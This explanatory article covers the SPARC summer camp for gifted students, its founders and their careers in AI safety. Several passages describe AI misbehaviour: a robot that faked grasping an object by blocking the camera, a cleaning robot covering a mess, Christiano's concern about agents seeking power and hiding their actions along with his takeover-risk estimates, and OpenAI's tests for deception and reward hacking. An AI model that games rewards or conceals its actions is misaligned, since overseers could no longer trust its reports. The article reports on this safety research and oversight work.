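# The instructors and staff of the SPARC summer camp and their later careers

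## What SPARC is and who founded it

The Summer Program on Applied Rationality and Cognition (SPARC) is a free residential summer camp in California for about 30 high school students with unusual ability in mathematics and science. It began in August 2012 at the University of California, Berkeley, and now meets at California State University, East Bay. It teaches reasoning skills such as weighing evidence, putting numbers on uncertain beliefs, making decisions and noticing one's own mistakes. Several of its founders and instructors went on to prominent work in machine learning and in AI safety, which is research meant to keep AI systems from causing serious harm.

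### The camp

Students may apply from any country. Most are in 11th grade or above, the last two years of an American high school, according to the program directory Borderless (*SPARC*). The staff read a written application and interview some candidates, but they don't ask for grades, test scores or recommendation letters. Davey (2018) interviewed the camp's director, Yan Zhang, for *Teaching Today's AI Students To Be Tomorrow's Ethical Leaders* and reported that most of the students admitted have won olympiads in mathematics or computing. The staff have also tried admitting strong writers, and Zhang was pleased with how that went.

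Families pay nothing for tuition, room or board. In a 2026 appeal on the crowdfunding site Manifund, *Supplementing Summer Program for Applied Rationality and Cognition 2026 SPARC*, the staff put the cost of a session at $100,000 to $150,000. The upper figure comes to about $450 per student per day. The first session lasted eight days and those from 2013 to 2018 lasted twelve or thirteen, according to Rice and Naik's *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality*. The 2026 session lasted eleven days.

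A normal day starts with three seminars, at nine, ten and eleven. Electives come after lunch, then activities and free time, and a speaker comes in the evening. The seminars have six to eight students each and are mostly discussion, according to the *Student life* page of SPARC's website. On two rest days the staff and students run outings and activities of their own. In 2017 the staff made half of all classes optional, and students still filled them.

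SPARC's teaching centers on probability. Students learn Bayes' rule, the formula for how much evidence should change a belief, and then practice calibration, so that about nine in ten of the things they are 90% sure of turn out to be true. Another class covers cognitive biases, which are systematic errors in judgment, such as the habit of looking for evidence that fits what one already thinks (confirmation bias). A class called "Statistical street fighting" trains students to test doubtful claims with basic arithmetic, and in the "Fermithon" they compete at estimating quantities without looking them up.

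The work on decisions is more personal. Evan Chen, who attended as a student in 2013 and 2014, describes it in *Things SPARC*. A class on "aversion factoring" taught students to work out why they keep avoiding something, such as exercise, and then deal with the cause. Another class covered posture, and in one on expanding one's comfort zone, Chen learned to climb trees. The technical classes depend on who is teaching, and have recently included topology, type theory, financial markets and AI safety.

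Three kinds of people work with the students, and their ties to the camp differ. Instructors teach the scheduled classes. Counselors, often former students, live with the students and look after them, and may also lead activities. Guest speakers come only to give a talk. Albert Ni, an engineer at the software company Dropbox, gave one on the mistakes that "math people" make later in life. A person can move between roles, as Chen did when he came back in 2015 as a junior counselor. Instructors also vary in how involved they are. *Seeking paid help for SPARC logistics*, the organizers' advertisement for a logistics manager, lists coordinating with visiting instructors as one of the duties.

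### The first session

SPARC came out of a small circle of people in the San Francisco Bay Area who worried about the risks of advanced AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on those risks, was called the Singularity Institute until 2013. Its people kept finding that others struggled to think clearly about the risks or dismissed them. In 2011 Anna Salamon, who had worked there since 2008, volunteered to look for a solution, and the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) grew from that effort. CFAR is a nonprofit that teaches reasoning techniques at workshops, and for years it was SPARC's legal and financial host. Many people in both organizations had ties to effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find ways to do the most good.

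The camp is about as old as CFAR. On April 20, 2012, the blog of Art of Problem Solving, a company that runs courses and forums for young mathematicians, advertised a free camp at UC Berkeley from August 6 to 13. It was open to anyone from rising freshmen to graduating seniors. CFAR did not announce its name until May and did not legally adopt it until July 10, less than four weeks before the students arrived, according to Rice and Naik's dates. In June, Muehlhauser (2012), the Singularity Institute's director, still listed SPARC among the institute's own projects in *Reaching young math/compsci talent*, at a cost of roughly $30,000. So although CFAR was clearly running the camp by 2013, MIRI was connected to it from the start.

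The organizers filled the places for that first week by mailing invitations to students they wanted, according to a comment written on their behalf under Muehlhauser's post.

### Who the founders were

The organizers planned for CFAR to run the second session, in 2013, jointly with Paul Christiano, then a doctoral student in computer science at Berkeley, and Jacob Steinhardt, then a doctoral student in AI at Stanford. The other instructors were to be Andrew Critch; Nisan Stiennon, a doctoral student in mathematics at Stanford; and Yan Zhang, a doctoral student in mathematics at MIT.

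Five years later Davey, writing for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, named Christiano, Steinhardt, Critch, Salamon and Zhang as the people who created SPARC in 2012. This list includes Salamon instead of Stiennon.

The 2013 plan and Davey's list don't really conflict, because the plan is about staffing and the list is about founding. The plan is good evidence of who did the work between the first and second sessions, but it doesn't show whose idea the camp was. Davey's list dates from six years after the founding, doesn't give anyone's role, and accompanies an interview with one of the five. Salamon may be missing from the plan only because her part was listed under CFAR's name. This is a reasonable guess, since CFAR's staff page lists her as a cofounder.

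Christiano and Steinhardt therefore have the strongest claim to being founders, since the early source lists them as organizers and the later one lists them as founders. Critch and Zhang appear as instructors in the early source and as founders in the later one. Only Davey names Salamon as a founder, though CFAR's role is circumstantial support. Stiennon belongs with the early instructors. Neither source establishes who taught the students in August 2012.

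The 2013 plan also makes a small error in describing Steinhardt as an alumnus of the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the world championship for high school students. It describes Christiano, the other organizer, and Zhang as alumni too. The Mathematical Association of America's list of American teams from 1974 to 2008 shows that a Yan Zhang won silver in 2003 and Christiano won silver in 2008. The IMO's official results place Christiano 116th that year, with 23 points out of 42. Steinhardt, whose last year of high school was 2008, is not on any of the listed teams.

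Steinhardt competed in a different olympiad, the International Olympiad in Informatics. In *USENIX notes*, Kolstad (2009), the coach of the American computing team, described taking four students to the competition near Cairo in August 2008. Steinhardt, who was headed to MIT, came 29th and won silver, six places short of gold. Whoever described the organizers in 2013 probably confused the two competitions. Biographies that repeat the claim are wrong, though the mistake doesn't change the caliber of the people involved.

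### What the record holds on staff

Few staff names are available for most sessions. The table lists the staff named in the sources above and on the camp's home pages, with Rice and Naik's dates for the years up to 2019.

| Session | Dates | Staff named |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | August 6–13 | Founders only, in Davey; no list of teachers |
| 2013 | August 5–17 | Planned staff: Christiano, Steinhardt, Critch, Stiennon, Zhang |
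| 2014 | August 4–16 | None |
| 2015 | August 4–16 | Chen, as junior counselor |
| 2016 and 2017 | August 2–14; August 6–17 | Christiano, Steinhardt, John Schulman and Michael Webb, each teaching in at least one of the two years |
| 2018 | July 22–August 3 (planned) | Zhang, as director |
| 2019 | July 24–August 2 | None |
| 2024 | July 21–31 | None |
| 2026 | July 22–August 1 | Zhang, as director; others by employer or field only |

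The only nearly full list of instructors is for 2013, and it shows who was planned to teach. Davey matched four teachers to six of the more than ten classes on AI and related subjects in 2016 and 2017, but did not separate the two years. According to an appeal on Manifund, the camp has run every year since 2012. That would include 2020 to 2023 and 2025, but the appeal has no staff lists for those sessions.

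The 2026 version of SPARC's front page, *Quantitative rigor meets personal growth*, welcomes new "students, counselors, guests, and instructors" without naming them, and the 2024 home page has the same sentence. The 2026 appeal gives a little more detail about the staff, who include, apart from Zhang, people from the AI company Goodfire, the AI safety training program MATS and the trading firm Hudson River Trading. For most years, tracing a person's link to SPARC depends on what that person or an employer has published. People who became well known are easier to trace, so any picture of the staff's careers will lean toward the successes.

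### Why they set up a camp

Muehlhauser's post was part of a series on how to "purchase" reductions in AI risk. Muehlhauser argued that making advanced AI safe would require new mathematics, so the institute needed mathematicians. It wanted young ones because they were more open to radical ideas, had not yet settled into careers and, he thought, were better at inventing new mathematics. SPARC was one way to reach them. It would have no classes on existential risk (threats to humanity's survival), but it would draw talented students toward "efficient altruism in general".

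Readers questioned the claim about age. One cited a 1988 review in which the psychologist Dean Simonton placed the peak of mathematicians' output in the late twenties or early thirties, but then remembered having once cited studies that suggested the opposite. Even by Simonton's figures, a 17-year-old is a decade away from the peak. The case for starting as early as high school has to rest on openness and unsettled careers, and Muehlhauser offered no data on either.

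A more practical objection was that existing camps could train the students and SPARC's organizers could approach some of the graduates later. Ross and PROMYS, two long-running American programs, had excellent teachers, years of experience and far more money. Another reader noticed that SPARC's dates overlapped with the final days of three of the seven best-known math camps. The organizers' side replied that Ross and PROMYS did not teach what SPARC would teach, and that "they don't put these young students into contact with us."

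The first half of that answer is fair, since number theory camps weren't teaching calibration or aversion factoring. In the second half, the writer concedes the point about recruitment by treating contact with the Singularity Institute's circle as part of the camp's purpose. When the objector asked for evidence that a new camp would do better, someone asked in reply what measure of effectiveness they had in mind, and the thread ended without one.

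Critch gave a wider rationale in an undated appeal from around 2015, *Summer Program on Applied Rationality and Cognition (SPARC) Fundraising*. He argued that mathematically gifted teenagers never apply their analytical skills to their own lives or to the world. He added that intuition copes badly with large numbers, so reasoning well about problems that affect millions takes deliberate effort, and the people best equipped for it ought to be involved. The 2013 plan had three teaching objectives in the same spirit: to give students mathematical tools for judging such things as public policies and charities, practice in spotting biases, and help with productivity and with talking to people.

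These aims are broader than Muehlhauser's but were always close to them. As evidence to donors that the camp was working, Critch cited former students who had joined or started groups at Harvard and MIT on effective altruism and the future of humanity. In *SPARC*, a set of slides from his time at Berkeley, Christiano linked the two sets of aims by arguing that the organizers could identify high school students with a significant chance of becoming top researchers, and that more thoughtful researchers would make technology more beneficial. Olympiad results lend the first claim some support, but the second is a hope for which his slides give no evidence.

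The promise to leave existential risk out of the classroom did not last. Christiano noted that the organizers had added explicit discussion of the ethics and effects of AI "this year". In 2016 and 2017, students could take classes on machine learning, AI safety and existential risk, including Christiano's "Effective Do-Gooding". Zhang told Davey in 2018 that the staff talked about effective altruism a great deal, "but we don't push the students to become EA." Zhang wanted future leaders in medicine and law as much as in AI.

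That is the director's description of his own program, and a teenager who spends twelve days among admired adults may feel pushed even if nobody intends it. Chen's account is useful because he attended as a student. His long list of what he took from the 2013 and 2014 sessions includes guarding his time, thinking in probabilities, writing more and dropping activities that added little to his life. Neither AI risk nor effective altruism is on it. But Chen added a note in March 2018 that his views had shifted and that SPARC had "changed direction substantially" since 2015, so his list is a better guide to the early camp than to the one Zhang was describing.

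## Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt and Andrew Critch

Christiano, Steinhardt and Critch were all students when the camp began, and all three later did research in AI safety. In August 2012, Christiano and Steinhardt had just graduated from MIT and were about to start doctorates, Christiano at Berkeley and Steinhardt at Stanford. Critch, a few years older, was nine months from finishing a doctorate in mathematics at Berkeley.

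### Paul Christiano

Christiano helped organize the 2013 session and later taught classes called "Irresponsible Futurism" and "Effective Do-Gooding", according to *AI Researcher Jacob Steinhardt* (Kumar, 2016), a page about a grant for the camp.

In November 2016 Christiano published the essay "Prosaic AI alignment". He argued that people might build human-level AI without fundamentally new ideas about intelligence, and that nobody would know how to align it. He concluded that researchers should work on aligning the kinds of systems they already had. Morgan S (2026), in *Prosaic AI alignment*, credits the essay with setting the field's standard way of thinking.

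Christiano put the idea into practice at OpenAI, where he led alignment research from 2017 to 2021. His best-known paper from that time is about reinforcement learning, in which a program tries things out and adjusts itself to raise a numerical score, its reward. That suits a game with points. It is much harder to write a formula that rewards a good backflip. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind replaced the formula with people's judgments, in four steps:

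1. The program moves a simulated robot or plays an Atari game without seeing the real score.
2. A person watches two clips of its behavior, each a second or two long, and picks the better one. The person can also call them equal or decline to compare them.
3. A separate neural network, the reward predictor, learns to give every moment a number, so that the clips people prefer get higher totals.
4. The program trains to raise the predicted reward. Its new behavior supplies new clips for people to judge, and the cycle repeats.

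The third step needs a rule that connects totals to choices. If the two clips have totals R₁ and R₂, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)). Equal totals give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73% and a lead of three gives 95%. Chess ratings predict the winner of a game in much the same way. Training adjusts the predictor until these percentages fit the choices people made.

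With 700 comparisons from a person, the method nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on eight simulated robot tasks. A one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour to make. The method did less well on seven Atari games, even with 5,500 comparisons for each. The programs learned a good deal in most of the games but often fell short of programs trained on the score. People judged less than 1% of what the programs did.

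The method's weakness is that the program learns to do whatever the predictor scores highly. OpenAI's 2017 post about the work described a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be holding the object.

The method is now usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and companies use it to train chatbots. People compare two answers to the same request, a reward model learns from the comparisons, and the chatbot is trained to give answers that the reward model scores highly. In 2022, people preferred the answers of a version of OpenAI's InstructGPT trained this way, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Some developers now train directly on the comparisons without a separate reward model, or have an AI system make the comparisons. Much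 of the training of recent models also rewards success on tasks that software can check, such as mathematics and coding.

Other researchers had trained programs on human preferences before Christiano and colleagues published their 2017 paper, and the team said it was following the same basic approach. They scaled it up by making it work with deep neural networks and a manageable amount of human effort. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel therefore overstates Christiano's role when he credits him with having "invented RLHF" (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). The paper is still first on the reading list for Roth's graduate course *Mathematical Foundations of AI Alignment*, taught at the University of Pennsylvania in autumn 2026.

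In 2021 Christiano left OpenAI and founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit. ARC is working on the problem that ordinary safety tests can miss rare failures. If a model does something catastrophic once in a billion conversations, testers who run a million will probably never see it. Winer (2026), in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, explains that ARC wants to use what the network has learned to estimate how often such behavior would occur, without observing a single case. Developers could then train the model to bring the estimate down. Winer calls this a "hoped-for pipeline", and several of its parts don't exist yet.

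ARC also had a team that tested what AI models could do. The team became a separate nonprofit, METR, in 2023. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, with access to the model's raw written reasoning and to a "railfree" version. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what it published.

Christiano became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, in 2024. The institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. He says on his website that he was technical lead at both and then became an adviser.

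He returned to OpenAI on September 9, 2026, in an oversight role. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was joining the boards of both the company and its nonprofit. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, specified that he has a seat on the foundation's board but is only a non-voting observer on the company's. He also sits on the foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety practices across OpenAI. He still leads ARC and advises CAISI, where he will take no part in model evaluations or in anything to do with OpenAI.

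In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He was partly concerned that training AI agents to get as much reward as they can, a kind of training he helped develop, might lead them to seek power and hide what they had done. He put the risk of catastrophe at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years, and described these figures as his subjective beliefs.

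By November his estimate had more than doubled. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reported that Christiano cited hundreds of new mathematical results from OpenAI and Anthropic systems as one reason. He also thought AI companies should stop improving their training algorithms until they were better protected against theft, which he expected to take at least months. He said he was speaking as a private citizen and admitted that few people shared his view.

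### Jacob Steinhardt

At SPARC, Steinhardt taught the most technical of the known AI classes. Kumar lists "Machine Learning" and "Tensorflow", the latter named after Google's software for building neural networks. There was also a course on graphical models, which are diagrams of how uncertain quantities depend on one another. Steinhardt raised money for the camp too, and the 2016 grant was in his name.

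He had begun his doctorate with a fellowship, according to the Hertz Foundation's *Jacob Steinhardt, PhD*. Much of his research at Stanford was about making machine learning reliable when the data are bad or unfamiliar. In a 2016 paper, he and his adviser, Percy Liang, showed that one can measure a system's error rate on new data without anyone marking the right answers, if the data come in three parts that are independent of one another once the right answer is known. This is like judging three witnesses who haven't spoken to each other by how often their stories agree.

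Steinhardt then worked at OpenAI. SCAI's *Jacob Steinhardt* (2025), a biography from a Singapore conference on AI, lists him as a research scientist there, while *Jacob Steinhardt*, a biography from the AI safety nonprofit LawZero, lists him as a postdoc. He then moved to Berkeley, where he is an associate professor of statistics. According to the Hertz Foundation, which gives no dates, he has also been a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, the foundation that was SPARC's main known funder for years.

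Steinhardt and six co-authors introduced MMLU, a test of AI models' knowledge, in a 2020 paper. Dan Hendrycks was the lead author, so LawZero gives Steinhardt too much credit when it also says he designed the test. MMLU has nearly 16,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law. Each question has four options, so random guessing would score about 25%, and the largest version of GPT-3 scored 43.9%. For several years companies reported MMLU scores with almost every new model, until the best models' scores were too close to the maximum to show which model was better.

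In October 2024 Steinhardt and his cofounders launched Transluce, a nonprofit that builds tools for examining AI systems, and he became its chief executive. Its tools include Monitor, which helps users see and steer what goes on inside a language model, and Docent, which helps them analyze the behavior of AI agents. Transluce's *Research* also lists investigations of agents loose on the internet, including agents that targeted American and Canadian government websites in 2026.

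### OpenAI's embedded assessors

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 16, 2026) named Transluce, METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire as four outside groups that would place staff inside the company. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR is to look for misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far.

Transluce had been campaigning for arrangements of this kind. It founded and chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of outside evaluators. According to Transluce's *Governance* page, the forum published an open letter in September 2026 calling on all the leading AI companies to embed independent evaluators, and more than 200 people signed it.

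Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of the pilot. For six weeks from early December, Transluce staff will study the tests that OpenAI uses to catch deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended). They can use a handful of models, including at least one internal model, and read the models' raw reasoning. OpenAI pays for computing but not for the work. It approves the staff, decides on requests for more access and can ask for redactions. Transluce can't publish results on internal models, but it will report which requests OpenAI turned down and whether redactions affected its conclusions.

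This is less than OpenAI had promised. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that evaluators would get "employee-like access". In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx objected that none of the assessors could read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two groups seemed able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that there were no standards for such work yet and that it expected to deepen the relationships. The critics are right that the access falls short, since Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz also thought OpenAI was retreating from its promise, but he welcomed the program and approved of all four choices.

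Transluce's independence also depends on its sources of funding. According to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*, 6% of its 2025 revenue came from OpenAI employees and 32% from employees of Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival. These were all unrestricted personal donations, and none came from the companies.

Under this arrangement, one SPARC founder's organization reports to a committee that includes another founder. Transluce gives its full, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee, on which Christiano sits, and can take complaints about access to the committee. METR began inside Christiano's organization. Goodfire has a looser link to the camp, through staff who work at SPARC. The people checking OpenAI and the people overseeing it come from a small circle, and some of them have known each other since at least 2012. None of this shows that Christiano helped choose the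 assessors, and a committee member who understands the work may well be an advantage.

### Andrew Critch

Critch's résumé partly fills in the missing list of teachers for the camp's first session in 2012. *Andrew J. Critch Resume* (Critch, 2016) gives his role as "cofounder and instructor" from August 2012 and includes the camp among his talks that month, so at least one founder taught at that session.

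He had already cofounded CFAR that spring, and in the same year he helped write a computer game that trains players in calibration. After his doctorate he turned down an immediate start on a three-year research post in mathematical biology and worked full time on CFAR's curriculum from May 2013 to April 2014. He then spent sixteen months as an algorithmic trader at Jane Street in New York, and joined MIRI as a research fellow in September 2015. The résumé, which is dated February 2016 but runs into 2017, lists him as still teaching at SPARC throughout that period. He also advised AlphaSheets, a spreadsheet company founded by former SPARC students.

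At MIRI he worked with Scott Garrabrant, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, Nate Soares and Jessica Taylor on *Logical Induction* (2016), a paper about uncertainty in mathematics. If nobody has worked out some far-off digit of pi, a sensible person would say there is a 10% chance that it is a 7. Standard probability theory requires the probability to be either 0 or 1, because it assumes that a reasoner already knows everything that follows from what they know.

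Garrabrant, Critch and three colleagues made this kind of guess precise by imagining a market. Each mathematical statement has a share that pays a dollar if the statement turns out to be true, so a price of 30 cents means a probability of 30%. The traders are all the betting strategies that a computer can run reasonably fast. By the paper's definition, prices are good if no trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. The researchers then proved that a computer program can produce such prices. The program simulates more and more of the traders and sets prices that leave them almost nothing to gain.

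It follows from that condition that if no fast program can find a pattern in the digits of pi, the price of "this digit is a 7" settles at 10 cents. If a family of statements is provable and a fast program can list them, their prices rise toward a dollar before the proofs are found. The probabilities also become well calibrated in the long run, and calibration is a skill SPARC students practice with ordinary facts. The paper shows that such reasoning is possible in principle, but the program is far too slow to use, and the theorems set no limit on how long good estimates take.

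In February 2017, Critch moved to Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), which the computer scientist Stuart Russell leads. There he and Russell showed that a machine serving two people with different beliefs about the world must gradually favor whoever's predictions come true if it is to make the best bargain for both. Their paper is also on Roth's reading list, in the same unit as Christiano's.

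The *Our People* page of the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) lists Critch as a part-time research scientist who spends most of his time as chief executive of the company Encultured AI. He also supports the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a nonprofit that employs staff for CHAI. The page is undated, and one entry still invites applications for fall 2024, so his position in late 2026 is less certain than Christiano's or Steinhardt's.

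### Ties before and after 2012

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, from June 2016, is the best evidence that the camp's instructors worked together elsewhere. Three SPARC instructors, Jacob Steinhardt, Paul Christiano and John Schulman, wrote it with Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané. At the time, Steinhardt was at Stanford, Christiano at Berkeley, Schulman at OpenAI, and the others at Google.

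"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" describes five problems that could lead a badly designed AI system to cause accidents, with a cleaning robot as the running example. The robot might knock over a vase because nobody told it not to (a harmful side effect). It might cover a mess instead of cleaning it up, so that it no longer sees any dirt (reward hacking). Its owner can't check everything it does, so it has to learn from occasional feedback (scalable oversight). It should experiment with mopping, but without putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet (safe exploration). What it learned in an office may be dangerous on a factory floor (distributional shift). A year later, Christiano tried to address scalable oversight in his work on human preferences, with Amodei again among the co-authors.

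It is hard to credit the camp with the paper, because the paper came out about six weeks before the 2016 session and Schulman's class may have been in that session or the next. He may instead have come to the camp because he already knew Steinhardt and Christiano from their research.

Some of the ties are older than SPARC. Steinhardt and Christiano both entered MIT in 2008, and Zhang was a doctoral student there. In the fall of 2011, Critch and Nisan Stiennon, another early instructor, ran a seminar at Berkeley on mathematics, productivity, happiness and decision-making, which seems very similar to the later camp. Critch's link to CFAR also predates SPARC by a few months.

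The ties to OpenAI, CHAI and Transluce must have come later, because OpenAI was founded in December 2015, CHAI in 2016 and Transluce in 2024. MIRI was involved in the camp from the start, but Critch didn't take a job at MIRI until three years later. Christiano wrote a technical report for MIRI in 2014 on probabilities for mathematical statements, the same problem Critch and his colleagues took up in *Logical Induction*.

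## Anna Salamon, Yan Zhang and the running of the camp

Anna Salamon and Yan Zhang are the founders whose careers have most involved running programs. Salamon built CFAR, which hosted SPARC for about a decade. Zhang, a mathematician, directs the camp.

### Anna Salamon and CFAR

Salamon has a bachelor's degree in mathematics from the University of California, Santa Barbara, and another in Great Books from St. John's College in Santa Fe. She did machine learning research for NASA and worked on the statistics of DNA from viruses that infect bacteria, according to CFAR's staff page. In 2008 she left graduate school in philosophy to work on AI risk at what is now MIRI. By her estimate, perhaps twenty people then worked on AI risk, doing the equivalent of about five full-time jobs.

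Salamon started CFAR in 2012 with Critch, Julia Galef and Valentine Smith; the EA Forum's *Center for Applied Rationality* lists the four as its founders. She was executive director until the end of 2016, when she succeeded Galef as president. That December she announced that CFAR would focus on AI safety.

Three years later, in *Progress Report & Future Plans* (2019), CFAR counted 66 technical researchers at MIRI, CHAI, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and the alignment teams of DeepMind and OpenAI. It found that 38 of them had attended one of its workshops, and it thought the workshops had played a real part in the careers of at least 15. The second figure is better evidence of the workshops' influence, because people in such a small field might well have attended anyway. But it is also uncertain, since CFAR admitted that neither it nor the researchers could say what would have happened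 without the workshops.

Of the 13 long-term employees who had left CFAR by then, five largely blamed burnout. In 2018 CFAR disbanded a volunteer council that had mishandled allegations of sexual harassment against a member of its community, and CFAR's executive director apologized for not overseeing the council properly. CFAR went on sabbatical when the pandemic came in 2020.

Salamon has since become a critic of the old CFAR. In a fundraising post for CFAR at the end of 2025, she wrote, "I was scared about AI risk, all the time," and said that at workshops she had judged guests largely by whether they might do AI safety work, give money or spread the group's culture. She was describing workshops for adults, not SPARC, but CFAR was hosting a camp for teenagers in the same years, so her account gives some support to the worry about pressure on SPARC's students.

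Salamon restarted CFAR in 2025 as a smaller organization that no longer tries to recruit people into AI safety. It held a workshop that November and scheduled another for January 2026 in Austin, each lasting four and a half days, with about 25 guests. The instructors are all part-time and paid by the hour. Duncan Sabien, a former curriculum director, spoke out strongly against CFAR, but most of the people Salamon heard from were glad the workshops were back.

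It isn't clear that the new version of CFAR can pay for itself. Most of CFAR's donations from 2012 to 2020 came from people worried about AI risk, many of whom gave because CFAR found recruits for MIRI. Salamon said she would rather close CFAR than go back to that model. CFAR could sell its venue in Bodega Bay, north of San Francisco, which would cover a few years' costs. In January 2026 its staff was Salamon and six instructors. Its board had three members, including Zvi Mowshowitz, the writer who approved of OpenAI's choice of assessors.

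### Yan Zhang

Zhang studied mathematics at Harvard and began his doctorate at MIT in 2008, according to his faculty page, *Yan Zhang*. He finished in 2013 and spent the next three years as a visiting assistant professor at Berkeley. During that time he was also a curriculum consultant for CFAR.

Zhang is now an assistant professor at San Jose State University. He works on combinatorics (the mathematics of counting and arranging things), blockchains and adinkras, which are diagrams physicists use to study supersymmetry. He does not list AI among his research areas.

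Zhang has long taught gifted students. He has mentored at the Mathematical Olympiad Summer Program, which trains contenders for the American IMO team, and at two research programs for high school students, RSI and MIT-PRIMES. He is also senior adviser at ESPR, the European camp modeled on SPARC. His biography on the ESPR staff page lists the mentoring roles.

Zhang became director of SPARC between 2016, when Christiano was still program manager, and his interview with Davey in 2018. Christiano started leading alignment research at OpenAI in 2017, which may be why he handed over to Zhang, though this is a guess. Zhang is the founder who has kept the camp going, and his own work has less to do with AI than that of the other founders.

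### Volunteers and a logistics manager

In 2016 SPARC had no full-time staff. Open Philanthropy (2016) named Christiano, Critch, Salamon, Steinhardt and Zhang as the camp's key people. All except Salamon worked on the camp unpaid. Her salary was mainly for running CFAR, and she spent only slightly more time on SPARC than the others.

The camp spent about $90,000 in 2015, three times the estimate for its first session. If it had 30 students for twelve days that year, it spent about $250 per student per day. SPARC had no reserves. The Future of Life Institute was giving it about $30,000 a year under a three-year grant, and Steinhardt asked companies for more.

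Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) then gave the camp $304,000, with $137,000 for 2016 and $167,000 for 2017. The first year's money was one and a half times the 2015 budget. It would pay for events for former students, travel, unexpected costs and half the salary of a full-time logistics manager. The camp could then save its donations from companies.

CFAR was to pay the other half of the manager's salary from its general budget. But in July 2016 Open Philanthropy gave CFAR $1,035,000, including $47,500 a year for that half, so in practice Open Philanthropy was paying the whole salary. The manager would spend half their time on SPARC and the rest on CFAR's own operations.

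It is unclear whether CFAR ever filled the post. Open Philanthropy planned to ask who had got the job, who was managing that person and how much time the founders had saved, but it published no answers when it renewed the grant in 2018. CFAR's list of current and former staff has nobody with a SPARC logistics title, though one of the several people listed in operations may have done the work.

Former students did some of the work of running the camp. In its *August Newsletter* (2019), CFAR reported that two of that summer's instructors had been SPARC students and then junior counselors. Other junior counselors were helping to run the program throughout the year.

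### Why Open Philanthropy paid

The foundation supported the camp mostly because of the people involved. It thought very highly of several instructors, some of whom were strongly interested in effective altruism, and the students were clearly very talented. It hoped the camp would broaden the students' horizons and make more of them aware of effective altruism and the risks of advanced AI. Some of them might then work on causes that Open Philanthropy was likely to support.

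Open Philanthropy also wanted to free up the founders' time. Christiano, Steinhardt and others were handling the camp's logistics themselves, and the foundation believed that several of them had more important work to do. Steinhardt told it that without the grant he would have to spend more time asking companies for money and might not raise enough. This is probably the most solid part of the case for the grant, because a doctoral student in AI who books travel loses time for research, whatever one thinks of the camp.

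There was much less evidence that SPARC changed its students. Open Philanthropy said the camp's impact was difficult to assess because the program was new and the students were still in high school. It relied instead on its impressions of the instructors and on conversations with contacts who knew the camp. Nick Beckstead, the program officer, spoke with SPARC's staff, who also reviewed the foundation's write-up before publication. Steinhardt advised the foundation, though it is unclear whether he did so before or after the grant. None of this is improper, but the people who vouched for the camp were close to its staff.

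Open Philanthropy's main doubt was about CFAR, which would employ and manage the new staff member. It had "some reservations about CFAR's management capabilities". Two months later, when it made the larger grant to CFAR itself, it judged CFAR's management and operations to be below the standard it normally expected, with only limited improvement over the previous two years. It made the grant anyway because it shared CFAR's aims, thought CFAR was good at drawing talented people into AI safety and hoped that better funding would fix some of the problems. It set aside $720,000 of the $1,035,000 for improving the organization.

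Open Philanthropy also wrote that SPARC had existed for three years, although it had held four sessions, from 2012 to 2015. This could mean three full years since August 2012, or the three sessions from 2013 on, when CFAR was clearly running the camp. CFAR itself counted the 2012 session, since it called the 2019 camp the eighth.

### How EuroSPARC became ESPR

The July 2016 grant also included $120,000 for a European version of the camp, EuroSPARC, which was to have ten instructors and about 20 students for eight days. That is $750 per student per day, three times SPARC's cost the year before, partly because the European instructors were to be paid. The money also covered travel and included a reserve for unexpected costs or CFAR's general expenses.

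The camp moved to Britain in 2017 and took the name European Summer Program on Rationality (ESPR). That year Open Philanthropy gave CFAR another $340,000 over two years for the camp. By then the plan was for it to last two weeks and take about 40 students aged 16 to 19.

In 2019 ESPR left CFAR and became a separate nonprofit under Jan Kulveit. He was then a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute and had helped start the effective altruism community in the Czech Republic. CFAR lent him one staff member, Elizabeth Garrett, for the first independent session. Kulveit now leads a research group on AI alignment at Charles University in Prague and is still ESPR's executive director.

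The organization behind the camp has been called FABRIC since 2023. It is based in Prague and runs several camps a year in Europe and Asia with money from Carina Initiatives, according to ESPR's *FAQ*. It also runs WARP with SPARC, a camp that alternates between Europe and the United States.

### The later grants

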